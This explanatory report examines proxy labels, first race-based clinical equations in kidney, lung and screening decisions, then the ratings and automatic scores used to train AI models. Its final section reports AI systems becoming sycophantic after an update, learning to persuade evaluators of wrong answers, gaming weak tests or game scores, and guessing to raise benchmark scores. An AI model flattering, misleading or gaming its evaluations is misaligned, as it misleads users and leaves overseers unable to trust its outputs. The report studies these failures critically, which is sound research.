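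Some of the others never qualified, for instance because doctors discovered their kidney disease only when they needed dialysis. But the policy also requires a record of an old blood test, and that record may be in another health system or no longer exist. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients whom one hospital considered eligible. The hospital obtained credit for 109. Another 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, and the other 61 had already had a transplant, left the list or died.

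Schold found that the share of modified listings varied between transplant centres. He suggests that some centres may have been better at finding records, and that patients with better access to care probably had more tests on file. If so, patients who had seldom seen doctors benefited least from the policy.

OPTN tightened the rules in September 2025. Programmes must now write down which records they search and tell every candidate, including those who joined after the original deadline, whether they qualify. Poff (2025), in the board's briefing on the change, reports that transplant hospitals were the only type of member to oppose it. The main objection was the work of notifying past candidates. Commenters also worried about people with mixed ancestry, because the remedy for race correction still depends on recorded race, and programmes consider only candidates whom the list records as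 Black.

### Equal estimates and equal waiting time

Kidney transplant candidates who join the waiting list before they need dialysis can build up preemptive waiting time. Elaine Ku of the University of California, San Francisco, and her colleagues asked which race-free equation would give Black and White patients similar amounts of it. They compared how long patients of each race spent with an eGFR below 20 (Medical Xpress, 2022). They found no significant racial difference with the creatinine equation, but they did find one with the equation that uses both creatinine and cystatin C, according to UCSF's *For Black Patients, Nixing ‘Race Adjustment’ May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (2022).

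This is the reverse of the ranking by accuracy, since the race-free creatinine equation has the larger differential bias. A likely explanation is that kidney disease progresses faster in Black patients on average, which leaves them less time between an eGFR of 20 and dialysis. If an equation underestimates their kidney function, they reach that threshold earlier, which offsets the difference. The threshold of 20 is a proxy for how soon someone will need a new kidney, and an accurate eGFR does not make it a better proxy. The study DocWire News describes supports this reading, because it concluded that a uniform threshold also disadvantages Hispanic patients, to whom the race factor never applied.

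Ku's team calculated the waiting time that patients could have accrued, not the transplants they received, and Ku said that other cohorts would need to confirm the result. An earlier study of hers suggested letting Black patients join the list at a slightly higher level of kidney function, a more direct solution that would bring race back into the rule.

### A revised score for donated kidneys

In 2024 OPTN also removed donor race from the Kidney Donor Profile Index, which ranks donated kidneys by how soon they are likely to fail. A higher percentage means a kidney is likely to fail sooner, and surgeons often decline those above 85%. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* compares kidney use before and after the change. Surgeons transplanted 71.5% of Black donors' kidneys after the change, up from 66.9%, and 72.1% of other donors' kidneys,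 up from 70.1%.

The proportion of Black donors' kidneys that were transplanted rose overall but fell within all four categories of the index. In the worst category it fell from 37.0% to 34.4%, and in the next worst from 78.9% to 72.6%. The overall proportion rose because the new formula moved many kidneys into better categories, where surgeons accept more of them. The worst category held 36% of Black donors' kidneys before the change and 20% afterwards. The number of transplants from Black donors still fell slightly, from 2,838 to 2,765, because hospitals recovered fewer kidneys. The figures do not measure how long the transplanted kidneys lasted, which the index is supposed to predict.

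### Lung results, surgery and benefits

Lung laboratories did not all switch equations at once. Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, surveyed American lung specialists and found only partial uptake, even though 95% of the 66 who replied worked in academic settings. Researchers have therefore mostly recalculated old test results with the new equations.

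The changes in diagnosis would be large. Epocrates' *Race-neutral equations enhance lung pathology detection in Black patients* (2025) reports that 19.2% of Black patients in the Boston cohort moved from normal to abnormal and 15.0% of White patients moved the other way. The reclassified patients' later lung function matched their new categories. At a public hospital in Atlanta where 89% of patients were Black, the proportion of Black patients with an abnormal FEV1 would rise from 37.4% to more than half. Doctors had treated the patients in both studies according to the old results, so neither study shows whether a new diagnosis improves anyone's health.

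Harvard Public Health reports the case of a man who went to a San Francisco clinic for a disability assessment. The spirometer, set to "Black", rated his lungs as normal despite severe symptoms. When he mentioned that one of his parents was White, staff changed the setting and reprocessed the same test, which then indicated significant disability.

The available figures for disability payments are projections. Healio (2024) reports that the average annual payment would rise by 17.1% for Black veterans and fall by 1.15% for White veterans. Several federal programmes still required race-based equations in mid-2025, so many of these changes could not yet have happened.

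White patients could also lose priority for lung transplants. In *Racial disparities in lung function by pulmonary function testing*, Guidot, Wood and colleagues (2025) examined transplant candidates with scarring lung diseases, for whom an FVC of 40% of the predicted value or less is severe enough for listing. Compared with race-neutral equations, race-specific ones gave White patients 37% higher odds of meeting this threshold and Black patients 18% lower odds. In the projection Healio describes, the patient who would gain most from the change is a 72-year-old Black woman with an FVC just under two litres. She would move up 150 places and wait four and a half weeks less.

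The actual effect of the race-neutral equations on transplants will be difficult to measure. OPTN replaced its whole system for allocating lungs on 9 March 2023 (Lyden, 2025), the same year that the American Thoracic Society recommended the equations. A simple comparison of transplants before and after 2023 would not separate the effects of the two changes.

The new equations could make it harder for Black patients to get lung cancer surgery. Surgeons use lung function to judge whether someone can safely have part of a lung removed, and the new equations make Black patients' results look worse. Sidra Bonner, who studied the change at the University of Michigan, warns in Michigan Medicine's *Impacts of the removal of race-correction in lung pulmonary function tests* that surgeons may overestimate these patients' risk. Her team tested surgeons' choices with written cases and did not count actual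 refusals. A lower result can therefore help a patient obtain a disability payment or a transplant but count against the same patient when they need an operation.

### Lawsuits over the old kidney equation

Black patients have sued over the time they lost. Robinson (2024), in *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility*, cites a Reuters count of at least ten lawsuits against UNOS. Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al* reports that a federal judge in Georgia allowed one of them to proceed in February 2026. The plaintiff, a Black veteran, is suing under Title VI, which prohibits racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The same month, Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026) reported that another federal judge was considering a class action against UNOS and the Cedars-Sinai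 hospital on behalf of thousands of patients.

Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports that UNOS has argued in a proposed class action that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals should calculate kidney function. UNOS's rules set the threshold of 20, but hospitals and laboratories chose the equation. The courts may have to decide who is responsible for a harm that required both the threshold and the equation.

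Opposition to the use of race in transplant policy has focused on a different programme, the IOTA Model, a payment scheme for transplant hospitals. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, says it has sued for federal records about the scheme, which it accuses of building race into the transplant process.

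## Decision analyses for and against using race as a predictor

Decision analysis estimates how much a revised equation helps a patient, which depends on the decision it informs. An analyst gives each possible outcome a value, called its utility, weights that value by the outcome's probability, and recommends the choice with the highest expected utility. Some researchers have used this method to defend race as a predictor, and others to show that leaving it out often lowers expected utility only slightly. Both groups usually assume that the label the equation predicts is sound, which many critics of race-based medicine doubt.

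### Why extra information cannot worsen an ideal decision

The most general argument for keeping race comes from Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*. They consider a doctor who must choose treatment A or B without knowing whether the patient is ill. The doctor will certainly use some facts, such as age, and could also use a further fact *z*, such as race. Let *p* be the probability of illness without *z*, and *p*_z the probability with it. Let *U*_A(*p*) and *U*_B(*p*) be the expected utilities of the two treatments. Then, averaging over patients who differ only in *z*,

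E[max(*U*_A(*p*_z), *U*_B(*p*_z))] ≥ max(*U*_A(*p*), *U*_B(*p*))

The right side is the best a doctor can do by treating all these patients alike. The left side is the result of choosing the better treatment for each value of *z*. The left side can't be lower, because a doctor who knows *z* can ignore it. The gain equals the share of patients whose best treatment changes, multiplied by their average improvement.

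The proof applies whenever race changes the probability of illness, even if race is not biological and does not cause the illness. Patients of every race then do at least as well as they would if race were left out. If a better input makes race uninformative, as cystatin C nearly does for kidney function, patients do equally well either way and doctors can drop race.

Manski and colleagues also use an invented example to show how equal treatment can harm both groups. At dose *t*, Black patients' health is 8 − (*t* − 4)² and White patients' health is 10 − (*t* − 2)². The best dose is 4 for Black patients, which gives them health of 8, and 2 for White patients, which gives them health of 10. A common dose of 3.5 removes the disparity but lowers both groups' health to 7.75. Someone might still prefer that result, and the economists treat aversion to disparity as a coherent goal, but they want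 its advocates to state it openly.

The proof has limits, most of which are stated in the paper. It assumes that the doctor knows the true probabilities and that one patient's treatment does not affect another's. The second assumption is false when patients compete for a kidney. The proof also assumes that the outcome accurately measures the patient's health and is not a proxy like the cost label in care management.

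The argument also doesn't cover race-norming, which adjusts the outcome itself by race instead of using race to predict it. The paper's example is the National Football League's settlement with former players who had brain injuries. The settlement originally denied compensation to some Black players because their cognitive test scores were compared with a different baseline. Separate lung norms treated measured air volumes in much the same way, so defending them requires another argument.

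### A patient near the screening threshold

Diabetes screening shows how the gain from using race arises and why it is often small. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, set the cost of a screening test at 1, including the patient's time, and the benefit of detecting diabetes at 70. Screening a patient whose risk is *r* is therefore worth

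70*r* − 1

This is zero when *r* is 1/70, or about 1.4%, close to the 1.5% threshold that current guidelines imply. The label is sound for this purpose because it includes the survey's blood tests.

A model that used only age and body-mass index was accurate on average but not within racial groups. About 2% of the Asian patients it assigned a 1% risk had diabetes. The expected net benefit of screening such a patient, in units of the test's total cost, is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 at the predicted risk, so the doctor advises against it. The net benefit is 1.4 − 1 = 0.4 at the true risk. If a test costs $100 in total, leaving out race costs this patient $40 in expected benefit.

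The opposite error affects White patients. Those with a predicted risk of 2% had a true risk just under 1.5%. If it was 1.4%, screening was worth 0.98 − 1 = −0.02, a loss of only $2. The loss was small, even though the prediction was off by almost a third, because the true risk was close to the point where costs and benefits balance.

Now suppose that a clinic can screen only people whose risk is above 6%. A race-blind model gives an Asian patient a risk of 5% when it is really 8%, and a White patient 7% when it is really 5%. The clinic screens the White patient, for a benefit of $250, when screening the Asian patient would have been worth $460. Correcting the mistake gains $210, over five times as much as in the first case. But the White patient loses a test worth $250, so using race now leaves someone worse off.

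Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, argue that this difference should affect how people judge the use of race as a predictor. For a patient deciding whether to take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, neither a high nor a low risk estimate is better in itself. But when hospitals allocate donor organs, every patient wants a score at the same end of the scale, and using race to change that score raises the same objections as using race to decide on a loan.

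### How much race adds in practice

Adding race as a predictor was worth about $1.50 per person across the whole diabetes sample. The average gain was $7.77 for Asian people and $1.60 for White people, but only about five cents for Hispanic people and four cents for Black people. Most patients gained nothing because their recommendation stayed the same, including 84% of Asian people and at least 93% of every other group. In their later review, Coots and colleagues put the overall gain at 0.2% of the benefit of having a screening programme at all.

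Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, repeated the exercise for three other conditions with risk models that doctors already use. They measure utility in units of one correct intervention, so a gain of 2 per 10,000 people is worth as much as treating two more people who need it, with no downside.

| Condition and decision | Risk threshold | Same advice with or without race | Benefit of the race-blind model, per 10,000 | Added benefit of race, per 10,000 |
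|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease, statins | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer, preventive drugs | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer, CT scans | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

No racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000. Rationing again changed the result. If statins were limited to people with a cardiovascular risk above 12%, about a quarter of the sample, using race would add about 80 per 10,000 to Black patients' gain of 533.

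A benefit of 2 per 10,000 may seem small per person, but among 100 million adults it is worth as much as 20,000 correct treatments. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that the total benefit is much larger than the per-person figures suggest.

Their method also cannot show that race makes decisions worse. They assumed that the existing models, which use race, gave the true risks, and made race-blind versions by averaging those risks across racial groups. A race-blind model built from scratch could use other inputs to make up for leaving out race, but that may be difficult. In the diabetes study, adding waist size, family history, income, insurance and several other factors did not remove the errors within racial groups.

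Replacing race in a calculator for urinary infections in young children changed many decisions but had little effect on expected utility. The developers substituted the duration of the fever and whether the child had had an infection before. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions. The calculator recommends collecting urine with a catheter, an uncomfortable procedure, if the risk of infection is at least 2%. The revision changed this advice for 34 of 112 Black children, 27 of whom would now have the procedure, and for 43 of 180 other children, 35 of whom would now avoid it.

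The new version detected infections more equally across the two groups, but average expected utility barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499. The gap in utility between the groups narrowed from 0.015 to 0.007, which could be chance in a sample this small. The utilities came from medical costs, so a measure that gave more weight to a child's discomfort might have produced a different result. The change in performance reflects the two new inputs as well as the removal of race.

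### When race repairs an unreliable input

A race term can be more useful when another input means different things in different groups. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines family history of colorectal cancer, which doctors use to decide whom to screen. A record with no family history may mean that no relative had the disease, or that the doctor did not ask or the patient did not know. If such gaps in information are more common among Black patients, a record with no family history should count as weaker evidence of low risk for them.

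The data covered 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they did not know, although slightly more of them developed the cancer within ten years. A reported family history was associated with 1.74 times the odds of cancer among White participants but 0.98 times the odds among Black participants, for whom it had almost no predictive value.

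A race-blind model had to use one figure for the effect of family history, 1.26, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. A second model included race both as a general term and as a term that let the effect of family history differ by race. This model no longer underestimated Black participants' risk. It raised their share of the riskier half of the sample from 66.1% to 74.4%, so in this case using race would have sent more Black patients to screening. The AUC for Black participants was only slightly higher, at 0.611 compared with 0.608 for the race-blind model.

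Missing family histories probably explain only part of these results. Even if as many as half of the Black participants without a recorded family history had one, and a family history raised the odds equally in both groups, the odds ratio would fall only from 1.74 to about 1.27. Other reporting errors must have contributed, or family history led some people to have screening that prevented cancer. Since fewer than 7% of participants reported a family history, most of the change in the high-risk group must have come from the general race term. Zink and colleagues suggest that this term reflects differences in screening, access to care and environment. The race term improved the predictions, but it made up for more than missing family histories.

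Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, used models to predict whether the cancer would return within three years of surgery in 4,230 patients of one Californian health system. The table shows the percentage of recurrences that each model missed by putting the patient's risk below 5%, and the net benefit as a percentage of the highest achievable.

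| Group | Missed, without race | Missed, with race | Net benefit, without race | Net benefit, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 62.7% | 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 65.7% | 67.5% |

Leaving out race produced more missed recurrences in every minority group. It also made predictions for Black patients too high at the low end of the scale and too low at the high end. The study concludes that simply omitting race can make care less fair.

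The net benefit results give less support for using race. Including it raised the false alarm rate among Asian patients from 64% to 82% and lowered net benefit for White patients, Black patients and the sample as a whole. An extra predictor cannot lower net benefit when the probabilities are known, but the researchers had to estimate them from a few hundred patients in each minority group. When they gave every group its own coefficients, the model became less accurate. Part of the problem is a shortage of data, so more patients from the minority groups would help.

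*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* reports a similar pattern. Without race, the model overestimated risk in some groups and underestimated it in others. With race included, it placed more of the Black and Hispanic women who later developed advanced cancer in the risk categories that might lead to extra screening, but fewer of the Asian and White women who later developed it.

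### The case for removing race

Critics can accept the arithmetic and still want race removed, partly because race is not measured consistently. Manski and colleagues concede that their proof works only if a doctor would classify a patient's race as the researchers did when they collected the data. This condition can easily fail, as it did when the San Francisco clinic changed a man's racial setting and, with it, his lung diagnosis. Unlike body-mass index, a racial category may not mean the same thing in different hospitals, and one as broad as "Asian" combines groups with different risks.

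Critics also object that race often stands in for social conditions. The health economist Andrew Briggs, quoted by Manski and colleagues, argues that this makes race unlike other predictors. If the real cause is polluted air or poor access to doctors, a race term applies the average effect of that cause to everyone of a given race, including people who never experienced it, and misses people of other races who did. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) recommends that clinical tools account for social and environmental factors instead of using race as a proxy for biology.

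Decision analyses usually leave out other harms of using race. In The EDU Ledger's *A new paper defends the use of race in medicine*, the critic Jones argues that doctors' use of race "creates a pernicious precedent" by encouraging people to think that races are real. Horsfall and colleagues add that race correction can reinforce stereotypes. Patients may also trust doctors less if they learn that race affected their results.

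The diabetes figures suggest that using race would do more harm than good if its harms, such as lost trust, were equivalent to more than $1.50 per person on average, or $7.77 per Asian patient. These are small amounts, but Coots and colleagues say that the harms of using race remain an open question. Until someone measures them, neither critics nor defenders can show whether they exceed the benefits.

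Manski and colleagues reply that anyone who would drop race but keep other predictors should explain why the social benefit outweighs the damage to care. They cite a study in which using the race-adjusted kidney equation narrowed the racial gap in prescriptions of metformin, a diabetes drug, because unadjusted creatinine had made some Black patients look too ill to take it. Manski and Mullahy told The EDU Ledger that they see the use of race as temporary, until researchers can measure environments and genes better.

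Some critics make the weaker argument that an algorithm should recommend care at equal rates across groups. In lung cancer screening, for example, one risk model with a 2% threshold would recommend scans for 74% of Black people in a large screening trial, 62% of White people and about 35% of Asian and Hispanic people. Coots and colleagues calculate that, to bring every group to 62%, doctors would have to raise the threshold to about 2.6% for Black people and lower it to 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic people. Some Black people would then miss scans likely to help them, and some Asian and Hispanic people would have scans likely to do more harm than good.

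### How a biased label reverses the result

The strongest objection to a race term applies when the label reflects unequal care. In a variant of the diabetes screening example, the label records only whether a doctor has diagnosed the disease. Two groups have the same true risk, 1.8%. Doctors have diagnosed every case in the larger group, which makes up 80% of the population, but only 60% of cases in the smaller one. The recorded rates are therefore 1.8% and 1.08%.

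A race-blind model predicts the average risk for everyone, which is 0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 1.08%, or about 1.66%. This is above the 1.4% threshold, so doctors correctly screen both groups. A model that includes race predicts 1.08% for the smaller group, which is below the threshold, so its members miss a test worth 70 × 0.018 − 1 = 0.26, or $26, to each of them.

| Patient | Label | Prediction without race | Prediction with race | True risk | Effect of adding race |
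|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian patient in the survey | Includes blood tests | 1% | 2% | 2% | Gains $40 |
| Member of the under-diagnosed group | Diagnoses only | 1.66% | 1.08% | 1.8% | Loses $26 |

In both cases, adding race makes the predictions match the records better within each group, so a developer who checked only calibration would keep the race term both times. The developer could not detect the second error from the diagnosis records, even with a larger or more balanced set. Manski's inequality is still correct, but it compares decisions based on true probabilities, and the model with race estimates the probability of a diagnosis. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that an informative input can worsen predictions of the intended outcome in this situation. Coots and colleagues and Zink and colleagues both warn that their results may not hold when the label is biased.

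Whether a race term helps also depends on the direction of the bias in the target. In the family-history study, Black participants had the higher recorded rate of cancer. If the records missed more cancers among them, the true gap was wider, and the race term moved predictions in the right direction but not far enough. Khor and colleagues inferred recurrences partly from patients' use of care, so the same reasoning would apply if minority patients' recurrences were easier to miss. In care management, Black patients had lower costs than equally sick White patients, so a race term fitted to cost would lower their scores when they needed higher ones. A high recorded rate can also overstate the true rate, since heavy policing can raise a group's arrests above its share of crime.

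In lung cancer screening, the effect of including race can depend on what a model predicts. A model that predicts who will develop the disease underestimates Black people's risk if it leaves out race. Another model predicts how many years of life a person would gain from screening. Coots and colleagues report researchers' concern that including race could lower this predicted benefit for reasons unrelated to the lungs, because Black Americans live shorter lives on average, partly due to poverty and where they live. Even if these predictions are correct, a health system that ranked people by them would give less screening to those already harmed by other conditions.

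Predictions of hospital admission raise the problem more directly, because the label is a decision by hospital staff. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* found that including race changed the predictions and might underestimate the chance of admission for some groups. The paper describes race as a probable stand-in for unmeasured social factors that affect both how patients arrive and how doctors respond. It suggests using race to audit such a model instead of as an input. But an audit against recorded admissions would have the same flaw if doctors had been wrongly sending some patients home.

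Developers of cardiovascular risk scores have changed both the label and the use of race. The early Framingham score did not use race and predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. The later pooled cohort equations added race but still left out heart failure. The American Heart Association's newest equations, called PREVENT, include heart failure in the outcome, drop race and use a measure of deprivation in the patient's postal area. According to Coots and colleagues, the developers report that the predictions are suitably calibrated for Black people.

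The PREVENT equations would make about 17 million American adults ineligible for statins or blood pressure drugs, including a larger proportion of Black adults than of White adults. Some researchers see this as a reason to restore race as a predictor. But the older equations overestimated risk in every racial group, and many of the people affected are probably close to the treatment threshold, where the drugs offer little net benefit.

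## Human ratings and automatic scores as training targets for AI systems

Developers of chatbots and coding assistants also have to choose a label. They start with a language model trained to predict text, then train it further by rewarding some responses more than others. The reward comes from people's ratings or an automatic score, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. Developers usually want responses that are correct and serve the user, so ratings and scores are proxy labels.

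### How ratings and scores become targets

The standard way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each response *a* a score *r*(*a*), so that the chance of a rater preferring *a* to *b* is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))

If two responses have equal scores, raters should choose each one half the time. If one response leads by 0.4, they should choose it about 60% of the time. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Correctness matters only as far as it affects which responses raters choose.

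Automatic scores do not need raters, but somebody still has to decide what to score.

| Source of the reward | Intended outcome | Label | How they can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired raters | An accurate, useful response | Which of two responses the rater chose | The rater misses an error |
| Users' feedback | A response that serves the user | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The user likes being agreed with |
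| Tests of a program | A program that works on every input | Whether it passes the chosen tests | The tests are too easy |
| Exam-style questions | Answers that people can rely on | Number of correct answers | A lucky guess earns full marks |

### Unlimited data on human choices

In 2015 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered whether an AI system could infer what people want from what they do. To isolate the difficulty, he imagined unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system would then have to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" and judged it wide open.

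People's choices depend on their mistakes as well as their goals. Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week may enjoy the suspense or may overestimate the chance of winning. More purchases would fit both explanations equally well. Telling the buyer the odds may not settle the question, because someone who keeps buying may enjoy the suspense or may not have understood the odds.

Separating what people want from the mistakes they make requires a model of human error. Developers cannot choose that model by how well it predicts behaviour, because a perfect prediction of what people do includes their mistakes. Predicting behaviour is enough if a system only needs to match a human expert, but Christiano was concerned with systems that should make better decisions than people. More data helps if mistakes are random noise, as most error models assume, but real mistakes follow patterns.

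A later theorem confirms that observers can infer nothing about a person's goals from behaviour without assumptions that go beyond the data. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because any behaviour fits the very simple explanation that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.

The problem may be manageable. People guess each other's goals better than chance, so workable assumptions exist, and Christiano accepted that simple ones are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another. A model of human error may not need to be perfect. Tiny biases in behaviour can in principle make the inferred goals completely wrong, but under some reasonable assumptions the error in the goals grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Developers could also collect judgements that people make with more time and information, which would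 bring the label closer to the intended outcome. A larger record of choices would not be enough without such assumptions or better-informed judgements.

### Correct labels but too few of them

A reward model can also fail because it was trained on too few examples. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this problem without human raters. They treated one large reward model's scores as the truth, used that model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They used the smaller models to pick responses. In one method, best-of-*n*, a language model generates *n* responses and the reward model selects the one it scores highest.

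As *n* grew, the true score of the selected responses rose at first and then fell. It followed the curve

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* measures how far the selected responses have moved from the language model's usual ones, and *α* and *β* are constants estimated from the experiment. The true score peaks when *d* is *α*/2*β*. Beyond that point, selection increasingly favours responses that the small reward model overrates, which is called over-optimization.

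More labels led to higher true scores and less over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not help, but training once on four times as many did, so the smaller set had contained too little information.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true score they could reach rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain over the original model were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only about 40%.

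The trend also held when the researchers added enough noise that 33.6% of the labels disagreed with the true ranking. The noise was random and mostly affected pairs of similar quality, so it averaged out. Neither experiment includes a consistent preference for one kind of wrong answer, which would not average out. Gao and colleagues call this omission their main limitation, since raters may choose responses that only appear to be what they want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball.

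### Ratings that reward agreement

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

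A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, and the ratings came from the people the model was meant to serve. Users who rate responses may not be typical, but OpenAI had also tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, stated preferences and usage, so it had much the same fault as the reward. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well.

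OpenAI's explanation is only an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how training on human ratings can make a model more sycophantic, even with unlimited ratings. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and assume that the reward model matches raters' preferences exactly. If raters tend to prefer responses that agree with the user over those that correct the user, agreement earns a higher average reward, and even light training on that reward makes the model agree more often.

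The researchers also tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken suggestion. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing responses had the higher average score. These reward models had learned from limited data, so more ratings might fix some of their errors. But an earlier analysis of human ratings, led by Mrinank Sharma, adjusted for truthfulness and other qualities and still found that raters favour responses that match the user's beliefs.

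*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a comparison of two responses doesn't show whether the rater chose the better answer or the more agreeable one. This claim seems too strong, since the reward models favoured correcting the user on most of the questions that Shapira's team tested. Raters' choices can carry information about truth, but not reliably enough for every prompt.

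### Wrong answers that convince raters

If raters cannot check an answer, a model could earn a higher reward by being more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

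Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved their work more often afterward. The last two columns of the table show how often evaluators approved the model's work on only the questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Source of the reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong work approved, before | Wrong work approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
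| Reading: general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading: judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Wen's team also trained models on the correct label by rewarding only right answers or programs that passed every test. These models were right more often, and evaluators' approval of wrong work rose much less. This resembles the care-management experiment in which researchers changed only the label.

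A re-examination has considerably weakened the reading result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code had cut the passages from about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. They estimate that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models had not seen the passages, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded good.

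Chandna's team repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the models the full passages.

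Much of the original problem was an input fault, in the terms used for clinical algorithms, because the model was missing passages it needed. More ratings would not have supplied them, but the labels were good enough to train the model to answer correctly once it had the passages. This is evidence against the idea that training on human preferences necessarily favours persuasion over truth.

The re-examination by Chandna's team did not repeat the human evaluations or the training with the task-specific reward model. The original researchers told the team that they had deliberately limited the evaluators' information because real evaluators also lack time and context, but their paper had not mentioned this. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that misleading behavior has occurred in products trained on users' ratings. But they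 doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training with hired raters.

### Tests and exams as labels

The programming experiment also used a faulty automatic score. The dataset averaged 34 tests per problem, but the reward depended on only the two that were easiest to pass. Wen and colleagues chose these because evaluators wrote only a few simple tests of their own. After training, wrong programs often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's program passed 58.3%, but the evaluator caught only the original model's mistake.

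Collecting more programming problems with two easy tests each would not fix this fault, but adding harder tests to the existing problems would improve the label. The experiment was also flawed because about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and the model had little room to write its programs. This may explain why the trained model's code was dense and hard to read.

In older examples, AI systems scored well on faulty measures without fooling anyone. One system, trained to earn points in a boat-racing game, learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. Another, trained to write summaries that shared words with reference summaries, produced barely readable text. In both cases the score was easy to compute and recorded correctly, but it did not measure what the designers wanted.

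Exam-style scoring affects a much wider range of models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that it encourages hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting doubt.

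Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first outputs "I don't know" for the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and gets four more right, so it scores 64 but gives 36 false answers. A developer who wants reliable answers but selects models by this score will choose the second. A test with 10,000 similar questions would make the developer more confident in that choice. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would change the scores to 60 and 28, reversing the ranking.

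Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for expressing doubt. They did not train models under different grading rules, so their paper shows an incentive to guess but does not measure its effect.

They also describe a cause of hallucination that more data could reduce. A model cannot work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, so it must have seen the date in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Repeating those birthdays in the text would help, but it would not remove the model's incentive to guess the ones it still did not know.

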